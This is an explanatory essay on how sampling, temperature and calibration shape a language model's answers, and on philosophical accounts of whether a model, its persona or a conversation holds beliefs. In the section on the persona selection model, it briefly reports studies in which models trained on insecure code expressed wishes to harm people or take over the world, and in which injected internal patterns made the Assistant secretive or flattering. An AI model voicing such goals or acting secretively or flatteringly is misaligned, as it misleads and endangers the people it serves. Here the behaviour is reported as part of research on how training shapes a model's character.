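# What a language model believes when its sampled answers disagree

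## How one language model gives many answers

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and estimates how likely each possible fragment is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers that developers fit to enormous amounts of text. To produce a reply, software picks one fragment according to the model's estimates, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice usually involves chance, so the same model can give different answers to the same question.

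As an invented example, suppose someone asks a model ten times, each time in a fresh conversation, which city hosted the 1897 congress of clockmakers. Six replies name Geneva, three name Lyon and one names Turin, and none expresses doubt. We need to understand how these replies came about before we can say what the model believes about the congress, how confident it is, or what an honest single reply would look like.

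### From prompt to reply

The fragments, called tokens, are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) explain the process for readers outside computer science. The network turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which refines the representation of how the tokens relate to one another. It then produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The software picks the next token at random according to these probabilities. After "Who directed Fight Club?", it may pick "David". It then adds "David" to the text and runs the network again, and may next pick "Fincher".

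If every reply to the clockmakers question were a single token, the answer distribution would be a list of token probabilities, say 0.6 for Geneva, 0.3 for Lyon and 0.1 for Turin. Real replies are longer, and "Geneva", "It met in Geneva" and a paragraph that ends in Geneva all give the same answer. The probability of that answer is the sum of the probabilities of every string that gives it. There are too many strings to add up, so researchers sample replies and count the answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 replies per question and reduced each to a short answer before counting. Ten draws would give only a rough estimate, since if six were Geneva, the 95% confidence interval for its true probability would run from about 0.31 to 0.83.

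Developers first train a language model only to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions, please human raters or solve tasks, which produces a post-trained model. Nearly all chatbot users talk to a post-trained model.

### Temperature and truncation

Before each draw the software can reshape the probabilities. The main control is temperature, written T. It divides every logit by T, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the results sum to 1:

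$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature (T) of 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. If the one-token answers Geneva, Lyon and Turin have learned probabilities of 60, 30 and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 78, 20 and 2%, while a temperature of 2 changes them to 47, 33 and 19%. In the limit as T approaches 0, the model always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. All ten replies would then name Geneva, even though the network is the same. The result "Geneva, six times in ten" therefore describes the model at a particular temperature.

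Temperature never removes a token entirely, which causes trouble in long texts. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that with a 3% chance of an implausible token at each step, a 500-token text will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model then continues from the mistake. Truncated sampling removes the least probable tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, which can be too many when one token is much more likely than the rest and too few when many are about equally likely. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, so the number kept varies with the distribution. At a top-p of 0.9, only Geneva and Lyon remain, now at 67% and 33%, and Turin can never be sampled. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the largest, and at the common fraction of 0.05 it keeps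 Turin.

Past a certain point, raising a model's temperature produces broken text rather than revealing hidden doubts or alternative opinions. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested thirteen models with downloadable weights at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The usual defaults are between 0.6 and 1.0. On a ten-option multiple-choice exam, six of the models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points of accuracy from the lowest temperature to the highest. Their accuracy fell because more replies ran to the length limit or never reached an answer, while the share of wrong answers did not rise.

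Some leading commercial models don't let users choose these settings. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave out temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities whenever the model reasons before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra always reasons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. An outsider can still ask these models a question ten times and count how often each answer appears, but only at settings the company has chosen.

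### Where the disagreement comes from

Some disagreement comes only from chance in the last draw. If the network assigns Geneva a probability of 0.6 and Lyon 0.3 when it is about to name the city, two draws from identical text can differ.

When a model writes out its reasoning first, random sampling can affect the answer early, by changing the reasoning that leads to it. One sample might start with Swiss watchmaking and end at Geneva, while another starts with French trade exhibitions and ends at Lyon. The reasoning may make each city nearly certain by the time the sample names it, so the final token can have a probability close to 1 in both samples even though they contradict each other. Disagreement between reasoning paths also may not reflect how likely the most common answer is to be wrong. On grade-school word problems, Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models reasoned in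 writing, their most common answer was almost always right, even though it had only a weak plurality.

A persona or a change of wording alters the probabilities before any draw. Adding "You are a guide in a Swiss museum" or rewording the question as "Which city hosted the clockmakers?" gives the network different text to continue. Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling but not this kind of variation. Post-training also sets a persona. As *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes, it teaches the model a chat format in which it plays an assistant who replies to a user. That role can affect measured confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, report that post-trained models are markedly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies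 it.

The count alone is not enough to tell which of these is happening. A split of six, three and one could come from a single prompt with a spread-out answer distribution, or from ten personas, each of which would repeat its answer every time.

### Three readings of confidence

Keeling and Street distinguish the three techniques that researchers most often use to attribute a degree of confidence to a model. Researchers can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, ask it the same question many times and measure how often it gives a particular answer, or present a claim with the words "True or false?" and read the probability it assigns to the token "True".

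In the clockmakers example, the three measures might give different figures for the same model and the same proposition. The model might reply "90%" when asked how confident it is that the congress met in Geneva, even though only 60% of its ten sampled answers name Geneva. It might then give "True" a probability of 75% when shown the sentence "The congress met in Geneva" and asked whether it is true. These differences are not due to arithmetic errors.

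The three numbers differ because they come from different operations. The "90%" is itself sampled text, and another draw might read "80%". The 60% is a frequency, which changes with the sampling temperature. The 75% depends on how the experimenter words the claim, and it may be inconsistent with the probabilities the model gives for other answers. The same model could give "True" 0.75 for Geneva and 0.5 for Lyon, which sum to more than 1 even though the congress met in only one city. The shares of ten samples always sum to 1, but this follows from how they are counted and isn't evidence that the model has consistent opinions. Whether a frequency is a degree of belief at all is disputed.

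The confidence a model should state also depends on when it is asked. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, distinguish the confidence a model states before it reasons from the confidence it states afterwards. The first should estimate how often the model's answers to the prompt will be right, and the second should estimate whether the answer it just gave is right. If the congress did meet in Geneva, the ideal figure is about 0.6 before reasoning and 0 after the model has answered Turin.

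### Calibration and AUROC

Researchers judge these figures by checking the answers to many questions. Confidence is calibrated if 70% of the answers given with confidence 0.7 are right, and likewise at every other level. The question answered with Geneva is therefore not enough to test whether its 60% is calibrated. Researchers need to take all the questions on which the most common answer makes up about 60% of the samples, and check whether that answer is right about 60% of the time.

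AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. If two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Assigning confidences at random would give 0.5 on average.

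A model can do perfectly on one measure and badly on the other. Imagine two models that each answer ten questions and get six right:

| | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 each | 0.60 each | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.99 each | 0.95 each | 0.39 | 1 |

Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Model A has no calibration error because it is right 60% of the time and its confidence is always 0.60, but a confidence that never changes can't help anyone find the four mistakes. Model B is far too confident, but its confidence is lower on every mistake than on any right answer, so someone who knew this pattern could correct for it by treating 0.95 as a warning.

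Whether poor calibration or poor discrimination is worse depends on who uses the confidence score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment, since a model that inflates all its confidences equally keeps the same AUROC. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, want evaluators to put discrimination first. A reader who receives one answer marked "90%" needs such answers to be right about 90% of the time, which favours the first view. A system that has to decide which answers to withhold needs scores that rank correct answers above wrong ones, and with a mediocre ranking it has to discard many correct answers to avoid errors. Published AUROC values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant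 discarding 52% of the correct answers.

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence and agreement across samples both had a calibration error of about 0.04, but agreement was more than twice as good at separating questions the model tended to get right from those it tended to get wrong. This comparison is loose because the pooled figures cover different sets of questions. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) instead found a small advantage for stated confidence. With eight samples per question on mathematical tasks, stated confidence averaged over the samples behind the majority answer had an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.79 for agreement.

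Calibration also depends on the stage of training. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why a base model's answer frequencies should be calibrated when it answers directly. If answers with a 70% share were right only 60% of the time, the model could predict better by shifting some probability away from them, and training to predict text should already have made such an easy improvement. Training on rewards or preferences doesn't push the model toward calibration in this way. In their comparison of three versions of one small model, the base version and a version tuned on example conversations were better calibrated than a third version also trained on preferences between answers. Little has been published about the calibration of commercial systems. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration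 figures.

### What "the model believes" could mean

Suppose the next reply is "The congress met in Geneva." Whether it expresses the model's belief depends on what that belief is, and the ten samples are consistent with several possibilities.

- The belief is Geneva, because that is the answer the model gives most often. The reply is then accurate, and the four dissenting samples were slips.
- The belief is a set of credences, 0.6 for Geneva, 0.3 for Lyon and 0.1 for Turin. A flat "Geneva" leaves out a good deal.
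- The belief is whatever the model reports or affirms when someone asks about Geneva directly, which puts the figure at 90% or 75%.
- Each sample expresses a belief of its own, tied to the reasoning path or persona that produced it. The Turin reply is then as sincere as the other nine, and there may be no single opinion behind them all.
- The belief is some state inside the network that stays the same across all ten samples and that the replies show only imperfectly.
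- There is no belief. The probabilities describe which text is likely to follow which, and the question of what the model really thinks about the clockmakers has no answer.

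## Arguments about what in the system could hold a belief

A belief needs a holder. When a person names Geneva on Monday and Lyon on Tuesday, one mind has changed or was never sure. Ten replies from a language model have no such obvious owner. There are at least five candidates:

- the trained network, whose fixed numbers produced all ten replies
- the persona, such as the helpful assistant in whose voice the model writes
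- the single conversation, so that ten fresh conversations contain ten separate believers
- the whole population of replies the model could give, each with its probability
- nothing at all

Much of the debate relies on a test for belief from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which Keeling and Street (2026) apply to chatbots in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. On this view, called interpretationism, a system has beliefs if attributing them lets an observer predict its behaviour accurately and with far less effort than a physical description would need. Someone who knows that a friend believes the shop shuts at six can predict when the friend will leave the house without knowing anything about the friend's neurons.

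Most philosophers doubt that behaviour alone is enough for belief. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute with a weaker notion, the quasi-belief. A system has a quasi-belief if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whatever goes on inside. Even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a map, which has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the flat. The notion is still useful here because it lets us ask which part of the system holds the opinion about Geneva without first settling whether machines have real opinions.

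### One network behind every reply

The simplest candidate is the network. The same parameters produced all ten replies, and whatever the system learned about Geneva or clockmaking is stored in them. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the boldest claim of this kind, that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They reject the objection that a chatbot "just" predicts tokens and start from plain observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions. They argue that something that answers questions knows things, and that whatever knows things has beliefs. If one such agent produced all ten replies about the clockmakers, it seems not to know the answer and to guess afresh each time, leaning towards Geneva.

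Keeling and Street object to treating the network as the believer because a commercial service may spread one conversation over several copies of a model, or over models of different sizes. The character the user meets may therefore not come from any single running network. This is a problem for the idea of an actor inside the machine, but less so for the claim that the network stores the belief, since copies with the same parameters store the same things.

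Their other, more damaging objection is that the network doesn't behave like something with a mind of its own outside the chat format. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers of a conversation, and the model continued as if the line were a field in a computer file. This fits the view that the network predicts text better than the view that it wants to help, which would have led us to expect a poem.

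### The simulator and its characters

In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus proposed thinking of a language model as a simulator that can run many different characters. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) developed this idea for chatbots. It starts with a base model, which only predicts text. To make a chatbot, a developer precedes the conversation with a short script that describes a helpful assistant and gives sample dialogue. The most likely continuation is then something such an assistant would say, so the model plays that role.

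Shanahan and colleagues compare conversation with a language model to improvised theatre. The model begins with every character that fits the script and narrows the range as the conversation proceeds, whereas an actor studies one character in advance. They call the base model, together with the sampling software and the interface, the simulator, and they call the characters simulacra. In their view, the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, but a simulacrum can appear to have them to the extent that the model plays a character who does.

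They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Suppose a person tells a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then asks whether it is alive (no), larger than a shoebox (no) and metal (yes). A human player would have had, say, a key in mind from the start. The chatbot has only the text so far, which fits a key, a coin, a spoon and many other things, and each further answer rules some of them out. When the person gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names one that fits all its answers, perhaps "a key". If the person then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may say "a spoon", which fits just as well. If it had chosen the key at the start, it would name the key every time. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web version of the game for students, in which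 the same history of questions and answers leads to different objects.

Shanahan and colleagues mention an easy way to change the result, which is to have the system write the object in a note that the user can't see. Regenerating the last reply will then bring back the same object, as long as the note remains in the text that the network receives. Models that reason in writing before they answer could write such a note in their reasoning.

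The game proves less about belief than it may seem to, because nothing in the training data or the conversation determines which object the model should have in mind, so it has nothing to be right or wrong about. A good model asked for the capital of France will answer Paris every time the reply is regenerated. The clockmakers question falls between these cases. There is a fact about which city hosted the congress, and the training data may contain some trace of it, but only six in ten regenerated replies give Geneva.

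On the simulator view, that split need not mean that anyone is unsure. The 60% is a prediction about what a person would write at this point, and the model writes as that person. Shanahan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to ordinary factual errors. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may say that France are the champions. They argue that, while a person who said this would hold a false belief in good faith, the model is playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018.

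One could instead attribute the belief to the whole population of possible replies. Unlike any single reply, the population contains all three probabilities and doesn't depend on the luck of one draw. But the population as a whole never does anything. Each conversation continues from its own answer, with no access to the other nine, so attributing doubt to the population would help us predict how often Geneva comes up, but not how any one conversation continues. Similarly, an electorate can split 60 to 40 without containing a single undecided voter. The population also changes with the temperature, a setting outside the network, even though changing the temperature adds no information about the congress.

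### The Assistant

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, extend the idea to post-trained models with what they call the persona selection model. On this model, a network that learns to predict text learns to simulate many characters, because predicting a story requires some grasp of what the people in it want and know. In one of their examples, Linda asks an ex-colleague for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job, and the network has to keep track of what she doesn't know to continue the story. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, which is the one users meet. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as it is with Linda.

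Their most telling evidence about belief is a case in which training on one subject changed the answers on another. A model trained to use archaic names for birds then answered that the United States has 38 states. The bird names have no bearing on the number of states, but they suggest that the writer probably lived in the nineteenth century, and the training seems to have made the Assistant a character from that century too.

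Training on insecure code similarly led models to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, as if the network had inferred that the programmer was malicious. The effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, because writing it on request is not evidence of malice. Evidence also comes from inside the network, where researchers have found patterns that respond to secrecy or flattery by people in ordinary text. Adding these patterns artificially makes the Assistant secretive or flattering.

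Some of this evidence could have supported the theory whichever way it came out. If the models had stayed harmless, a defender of the theory could have said they had learned to play a careless programmer, since most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. The fair comparison is with the same model before the extra training, and hostile replies did become more common, though they were still rare. The result with the bird names is harder to explain away, since few modern writers use those names. A surprising prediction made in advance would be stronger evidence than either result.

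Marks and colleagues also describe the nineteenth-century case as a rise in "the LLM's credence" about when the Assistant lives. Their account therefore allows for uncertainty in two places. The network might spread its credence over several characters, each sure of a different city, in which case the clockmakers split is a disagreement among characters. Or it might place its credence on a single Assistant who doesn't know the answer and guesses, in which case the split reflects that one character's ignorance. If post-training narrows the range of characters, ten replies from a post-trained model should look more like one author's guesses, and less like the work of ten authors, than ten replies from a base model would.

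The Turin reply could also be a malfunction. Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself within one reply when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, and Marks and colleagues suspect that the network tried and failed to portray a coherent character. If the Turin reply was a similar mistake, it would not show what the network or the character believes.

It is unclear how long the persona selection model will remain useful. Developers now do much more training by trial and error on tasks, which could turn the network into something quite different from a predictor of text that plays a character. It would then be hard to distinguish the network from the Assistant. Marks and colleagues take this possibility seriously. Their impression, which they did not test by measurement, was that the persona selection model did not become a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

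### Ten conversations, ten believers

Marks and colleagues treat talk of the Assistant's beliefs mainly as a good way to predict what it will do. Keeling and Street argue that, if Dennett is right, the character plausibly does have a mind. They begin with a case where the same argument fails. Roberta is playing a ruthless queen in a game of *Dungeons & Dragons* with Callum. Callum can predict the queen's next move from her desire for order at court, so at first sight she passes Dennett's test for having a mind. But Roberta's own mind explains the queen's moves equally well, and also explains what happens when Roberta drops the role to argue about the rules, so there is no need to suppose that the queen has a mind of her own.

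They argue that a chatbot has no counterpart to Roberta, because the network has no coherent psychology outside the role. On this view, the simplest account is that the character holds the beliefs that predict the conversation. They also reject the suggestion that users merely imagine the character, as the castaway in the film *Cast Away* imagines a personality for a volleyball named Wilson. Two castaways who separately guessed at Wilson's opinions would have no reason to agree, since the ball does nothing to correct them. A chatbot's replies can show that a user's guess is wrong, so two users can arrive at the same view of the character.

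Keeling and Street's argument depends heavily on the claim that there is no Roberta. If researchers found that the network carried stable opinions from one role to the next, the same reasoning would imply that the beliefs belong to the network, just as it implies that the queen's beliefs belong to Roberta.

Keeling and Street locate the character in the conversation between user and model. They regard characters that the network could play but isn't playing as only potential minds. Ten fresh conversations share no memories, so they would contain ten separate characters, if they contain any. They concede that a thin role such as "You are a pirate" may need no psychology to explain it. A one-line answer to a question about clockmakers offers even less to interpret.

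Chalmers also settles on the conversation, and Congdon recounts how he eliminates the alternatives. He rejects the model itself because it is a set of numbers, which compute nothing until hardware runs them. He rejects a particular machine because it serves many users at once and a conversation can move between machines. He also rejects a virtual copy of the model that runs on several machines, because a service can switch models halfway through a conversation without seeming to destroy whatever the user is talking to. That leaves the thread, a chain of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation so far.

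The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that such a chain is not a companion. One reply might come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, with only a written record connecting them. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* relays Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which is real even though it also depends on machines around the world.

On the thread view, six conversations have the quasi-belief that the congress met in Geneva, three that it met in Lyon, and one that it met in Turin. None of them has to be unsure for their answers to differ. Congdon doubts that such states should be called beliefs. A model's apparent beliefs can reverse as soon as a user tells it to act as a villain, so Congdon considers them predictions tied to a context rather than a psychological state.

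Timing is another difficulty. If the model answers directly, all ten threads contain the same text and give the same probabilities until the software draws the city. A thread can't have named Geneva because it already believed the answer was Geneva, since until then it was identical to the thread that named Turin. If the model reasons in writing first, the threads diverge earlier, and the answer can follow from something already in the conversation.

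### Fictional characters and no believer

*Fictionalism about Personas* (2026) sorts theories of personas into three groups. Realists hold that the model actually has the persona's mental states, simulationists that it simulates the persona, and fictionalists that the persona is a fictional character the model generates. The paper defends fictionalism and objects that realists can't explain how training would produce a persona's mental states. Simulationism, taken literally, raises hard conceptual questions, such as whether a simulated belief is itself a belief, or what the model is simulating when it plays an Assistant that never existed.

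For a fictionalist, "the Assistant believes it was Geneva" can be true in the same way as "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street". Fiction can contain gaps and contradictions. Dr Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in one Holmes novel and in his leg in the next, and no hidden fact about Watson settles which is right. The ten replies about the clockmakers would then be like ten drafts of one scene. The six-three-one split would describe how the model tends to write the scene, and there would be nothing further to discover about what the character thinks.

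Mallory's earlier fictionalist paper, *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), held that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless and that users make believe that it has meaning. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) objects that this view misses how advanced chatbots differ from simple machines such as calculators, since people could play the same game of make-believe with either. The objection is weaker against the newer version of fictionalism, in which the model, not the user, produces the character, because a calculator produces no character whose supposed opinions would help anyone predict its next output.

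A chatbot also differs from a fictional character like Frodo because it can respond to what a particular user has just written. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* therefore calls it a virtual entity rather than a fictional one. Fictionalists can accept that the exchange is real and still deny that the chatbot has beliefs, but they then have to explain why treating the character as a believer works so well. Their best explanation is that the model learned from text by people who did have beliefs.

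### Observations that could separate the views

Regenerating replies from different points would help distinguish disagreement from ignorance. Researchers could cut each reply off just before it names the city and sample the rest many times. If a passage about Swiss watchmaking leads to Geneva every time, the text has already fixed the answer, and the original split came from differences between reasoning paths or characters. If the six-three-one split recurs from every starting point, no character had settled on an answer before the city was sampled. The split would then reflect either one unsure mind guessing or a prediction about what writers would say.

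A second question could test whether characters come with settled opinions. It could cover another topic on which French and Swiss sources disagree and 30% of replies give the French answer. If one mind guesses separately on each question, about 9% of conversations that include both questions should give Lyon and the French answer. If instead 30% of conversations feature a speaker who trusts French sources, the figure could be as high as 30%. The result would be hard to interpret, though, because the model continues from the reply that named Lyon, and the French character might exist only because of that first answer.

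Researchers can try to distinguish the network from its characters by looking for something that stays the same when the speaker changes. Marks and colleagues wrote a text in the user's voice in which a coin toss decided between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one it tends to avoid. When the model continued the text, the coin came up for the preferred task 88% of the time and for the other task 1% of the time. The Assistant's preference had affected what the model wrote as the user, whereas the base model showed no such bias.

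Marks and colleagues take this as evidence that a post-trained model is no longer purely a predictor. They leave open whether the preference belongs to the network or to something like an author who writes both parts. The equivalent for belief would be an internal record of Geneva that persists while a character insists on Lyon. Researchers look for this kind of record when they probe role-playing models.

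Sampling more replies won't decide between realism and fictionalism, because both predict replies like a believer's. *Fictionalism about Personas* recommends that researchers who study the inside of networks distinguish the model's properties from those of its characters. Realism would gain support if they found a state that functioned as one particular character's belief. That state would have to form when the character learned something, guide the character's later answers, and have no influence once the model switched to another character.

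## Arguments about whether answer frequencies measure confidence

If answer frequencies measure confidence, then the model, or its Assistant, is 60% confident in Geneva, because six of the ten replies about the clockmakers named it. Keeling and Street examined this inference in 2024. They argued that researchers who attribute confidence to models mean it literally, and that such confidence plausibly exists, though the evidence is inconclusive. They also argued that even if it exists, the usual measurements may not track it.

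### What researchers mean, and whether it exists

Keeling and Street reject the view that "confidence" is shorthand for the probability of the next token, because researchers also attribute confidence in claims about films or chemistry. Another view is that the word refers to a number that engineers extract and calibrate because it is useful, whatever goes on in the model. But developers say they want honest models, and some warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. This warning makes sense only if the model has a real confidence that could differ from the imitation. The argument concerns what these developers intend, and someone who only wants to know which answers to double-check can use the same numbers without deciding whether the model has real confidence.

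The two traditional accounts of credence, or degree of belief, are mentalism and behaviourism. Mentalists take a credence to be a real mental state that combines with desires to cause behaviour. Behaviourists take it to be a number that an observer derives from an agent's pattern of choices, which need not correspond to anything inside the agent. Keeling and Street adopt the mentalist reading because researchers usually support their claims about models' credences with stated numbers and answer counts rather than consistent choices.

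The case for thinking that language models have degrees of confidence is that these would explain what models can do. A model can move through a simulated environment with commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. But it may just have learned how such descriptions usually go. Researchers have also trained small separate networks, known as probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, and the probes do better than chance. However, that activity might reflect something other than belief. Even if it records something like belief, it might mark statements only as true or false, without degrees.

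*Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a further reason to doubt that base models have beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, unlike something merely imagined. Training to predict text corrects a network's internal states only when they predict badly, so a false state that helps prediction is not defective and therefore not a belief. Training for truthfulness can make truth the standard for these states. If this is right, post-training may create beliefs while worsening the calibration of the answer frequencies meant to measure them.

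Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think it is a mistake to infer how a system works from what its training rewarded. Evolution rewarded reproduction, yet people track the truth in many matters because doing so helps them. A network could likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. The disagreement is over whether a state's purpose or what it does makes it a belief.

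### Draws, settings and a partial repair

Keeling and Street conclude that no single report can directly reveal a credence, because a stated confidence is itself a random draw. A hundred reports that nearly all fall between 93 and 97% would be better evidence, but using them means counting answers. Their argument is stronger against treating a single report as exact than against treating it as useful, because when reports cluster that tightly, one is almost as good as a hundred.

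They are more hopeful about counting answers. But the counts also depend on temperature and top-p, and changing these settings can't change a credence stored in the network's parameters. They therefore suggest sampling at temperature 1, the usual value in training, without truncation, so that the samples follow the probabilities the model learned.

This correction works best for base models. A post-trained model's probabilities also reflect what raters liked and what earned rewards, so even at temperature 1 they are no longer purely estimates of how text continues. Outsiders can't apply the correction to the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies don't let users change these settings. The correction also doesn't remove the effect of wording, since two prompts that mean the same thing can produce different counts.

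### From tokens to propositions

Researchers can avoid sampling by reading a model's probabilities directly. But these are probabilities of tokens, while a credence concerns a proposition, which is what a sentence claims. Keeling and Street look for a "bridge principle" that converts one into the other. Let X be the proposition that the congress met in Geneva, and let s be the prompt "Did the congress meet in Geneva?" Suppose the model gives these probabilities for the next token:

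| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.40 |
| "Sure", "Absolutely" and other affirmatives | 0.10 |
| "No" and its equivalents | 0.20 |
| "Probably", "perhaps", "unsure" and similar | 0.25 |
| "Triangle" and other irrelevant tokens | 0.05 |

The simple bridge principle equates the credence with the probability of "Yes":

$$cr(X) = P(\text{Yes} \mid s)$$

This gives 0.40. It fails because "Sure" and "Absolutely" affirm the proposition just as well.

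The additive principle sums over the set A of all affirmative tokens:

$$cr(X) = \sum_{t \in A} P(t \mid s)$$

The credence in Geneva is now 0.50, but the denials total only 0.20, so the credences for and against Geneva sum to 0.70. Some of the remaining 0.30 went to tokens like "triangle", which express no attitude to the question.

The normalised principle leaves out such tokens by dividing by the total for affirmatives and denials, where D is the set of denials:

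$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{t \in A} P(t \mid s)}{\sum_{t \in A} P(t \mid s) + \sum_{t \in D} P(t \mid s)}$$

The result is 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71. This time the counterexample is "probably", which is neither a yes nor a no. It still expresses an attitude to Geneva, so there is no good reason to discard it along with "triangle". Including it is also difficult, because we would have to combine the model's probability of using the word with the confidence the word expresses.

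*Are language models rational?* defends the normalised formula. It splits "I am quite sure that it was Geneva" into a plain assent and a comment on the speaker's own state, and counts only plain answers. Researchers can then check whether a model's hedges match its credences. This check would be partly circular if the hedges had helped define the credences.

The formula handles "quite sure" better than "unsure". If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.02, "No" 0.01 and "I don't know" 0.97, the formula assigns it a credence of 0.67 in "Yes". A defender could say that someone who doesn't know may still lean two to one when pressed. But the figure is based on only 3% of the probability, and the other 97% might have split differently if the model had been forced to choose.

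Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, avoided most of these problems by using an artificial language with no word for "sure" or "probably". Each sentence orders two of 200 named objects, using R for "less than" or S for "greater than". The model's credence in "a R b" is the probability it gives to R when the experimenters hide the symbol. Even so, the models had incoherent credences after training on consistent texts. They became more coherent after further training on text they had generated themselves. Matching tokens to propositions unambiguously therefore doesn't guarantee that the resulting numbers behave like rational degrees of belief.

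### The missing link between credence and frequency

Even with the settings fixed, Keeling and Street know of no mechanism that would reliably make the frequency of an answer match the model's credence in it. In people, the two often differ. Someone who is 60% confident in Geneva and has to name one city will say Geneva every time, because it is the best guess.

Icard, in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, describes the hypothesis that the brain can generate possible situations, and that a person's credence in something is how often it would come up in them. To judge whether a room with a stove also has a sink, we would imagine a few rooms with stoves and notice how many have sinks. The brain would never have to store the credence as a number. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, similarly propose that human probability judgments start from relative frequencies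 in a mental sample.

How often such a mind names Geneva depends on how many situations it generates before it answers. Suppose the city is Geneva in 60% of the situations it generates, Lyon in 30% and Turin in 10%. If it generates one situation and answers from that, it names Geneva 60% of the time. If it generates three and reports the most common city, breaking ties at random, it names Geneva 68% of the time, and with many situations this approaches 100%. Only the mind that answers from a single situation has answer frequencies equal to its credences. A language model that answers directly resembles this mind, while one that considers several cities in its reasoning may be closer to a mind that generates several situations.

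A roulette wheel also has stable frequencies, so Icard adds that the probabilities must capture how plausible things look to the agent, respond to evidence and, together with desires, guide action. We could test the response to evidence by adding to the prompt a document that names Lyon and checking whether Geneva's share falls. It is less clear that the 60% guides action, since in each conversation the model acts only on the answer it gave there.

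According to *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, a model that answers immediately is typically not weighing evidence. Its answer derives from human answers in relevant training documents, especially documents that resemble the sources of true answers during later training. Geneva's 60% might then mostly reflect how many documents name Geneva rather than the model's confidence. If most of those documents copied one unreliable almanac, a historian who noticed would discount them, but a model that follows the documents might not. This explanation applies less well to a model that reasons in writing before answering.

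Nakkiran and colleagues' 2025 account of why base models become calibrated may supply part of the missing mechanism, although it links answer frequencies to correctness rather than credence. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) has a more modest aim. It treats the response distribution as an indirect measurement made under a stated choice of prompts, and does not examine the model's internal states in its experiment. On this approach, the 60% can be useful even if the model has no credence.

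### What an internal belief would have to do

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the network. We can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings, and it is unclear whether it would care about money. Researchers can, however, inspect and change every number in the network. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like internal state, each of which a state can meet to different degrees. We can also use these criteria to judge how far an answer distribution, which is not an internal state, could stand in for one.

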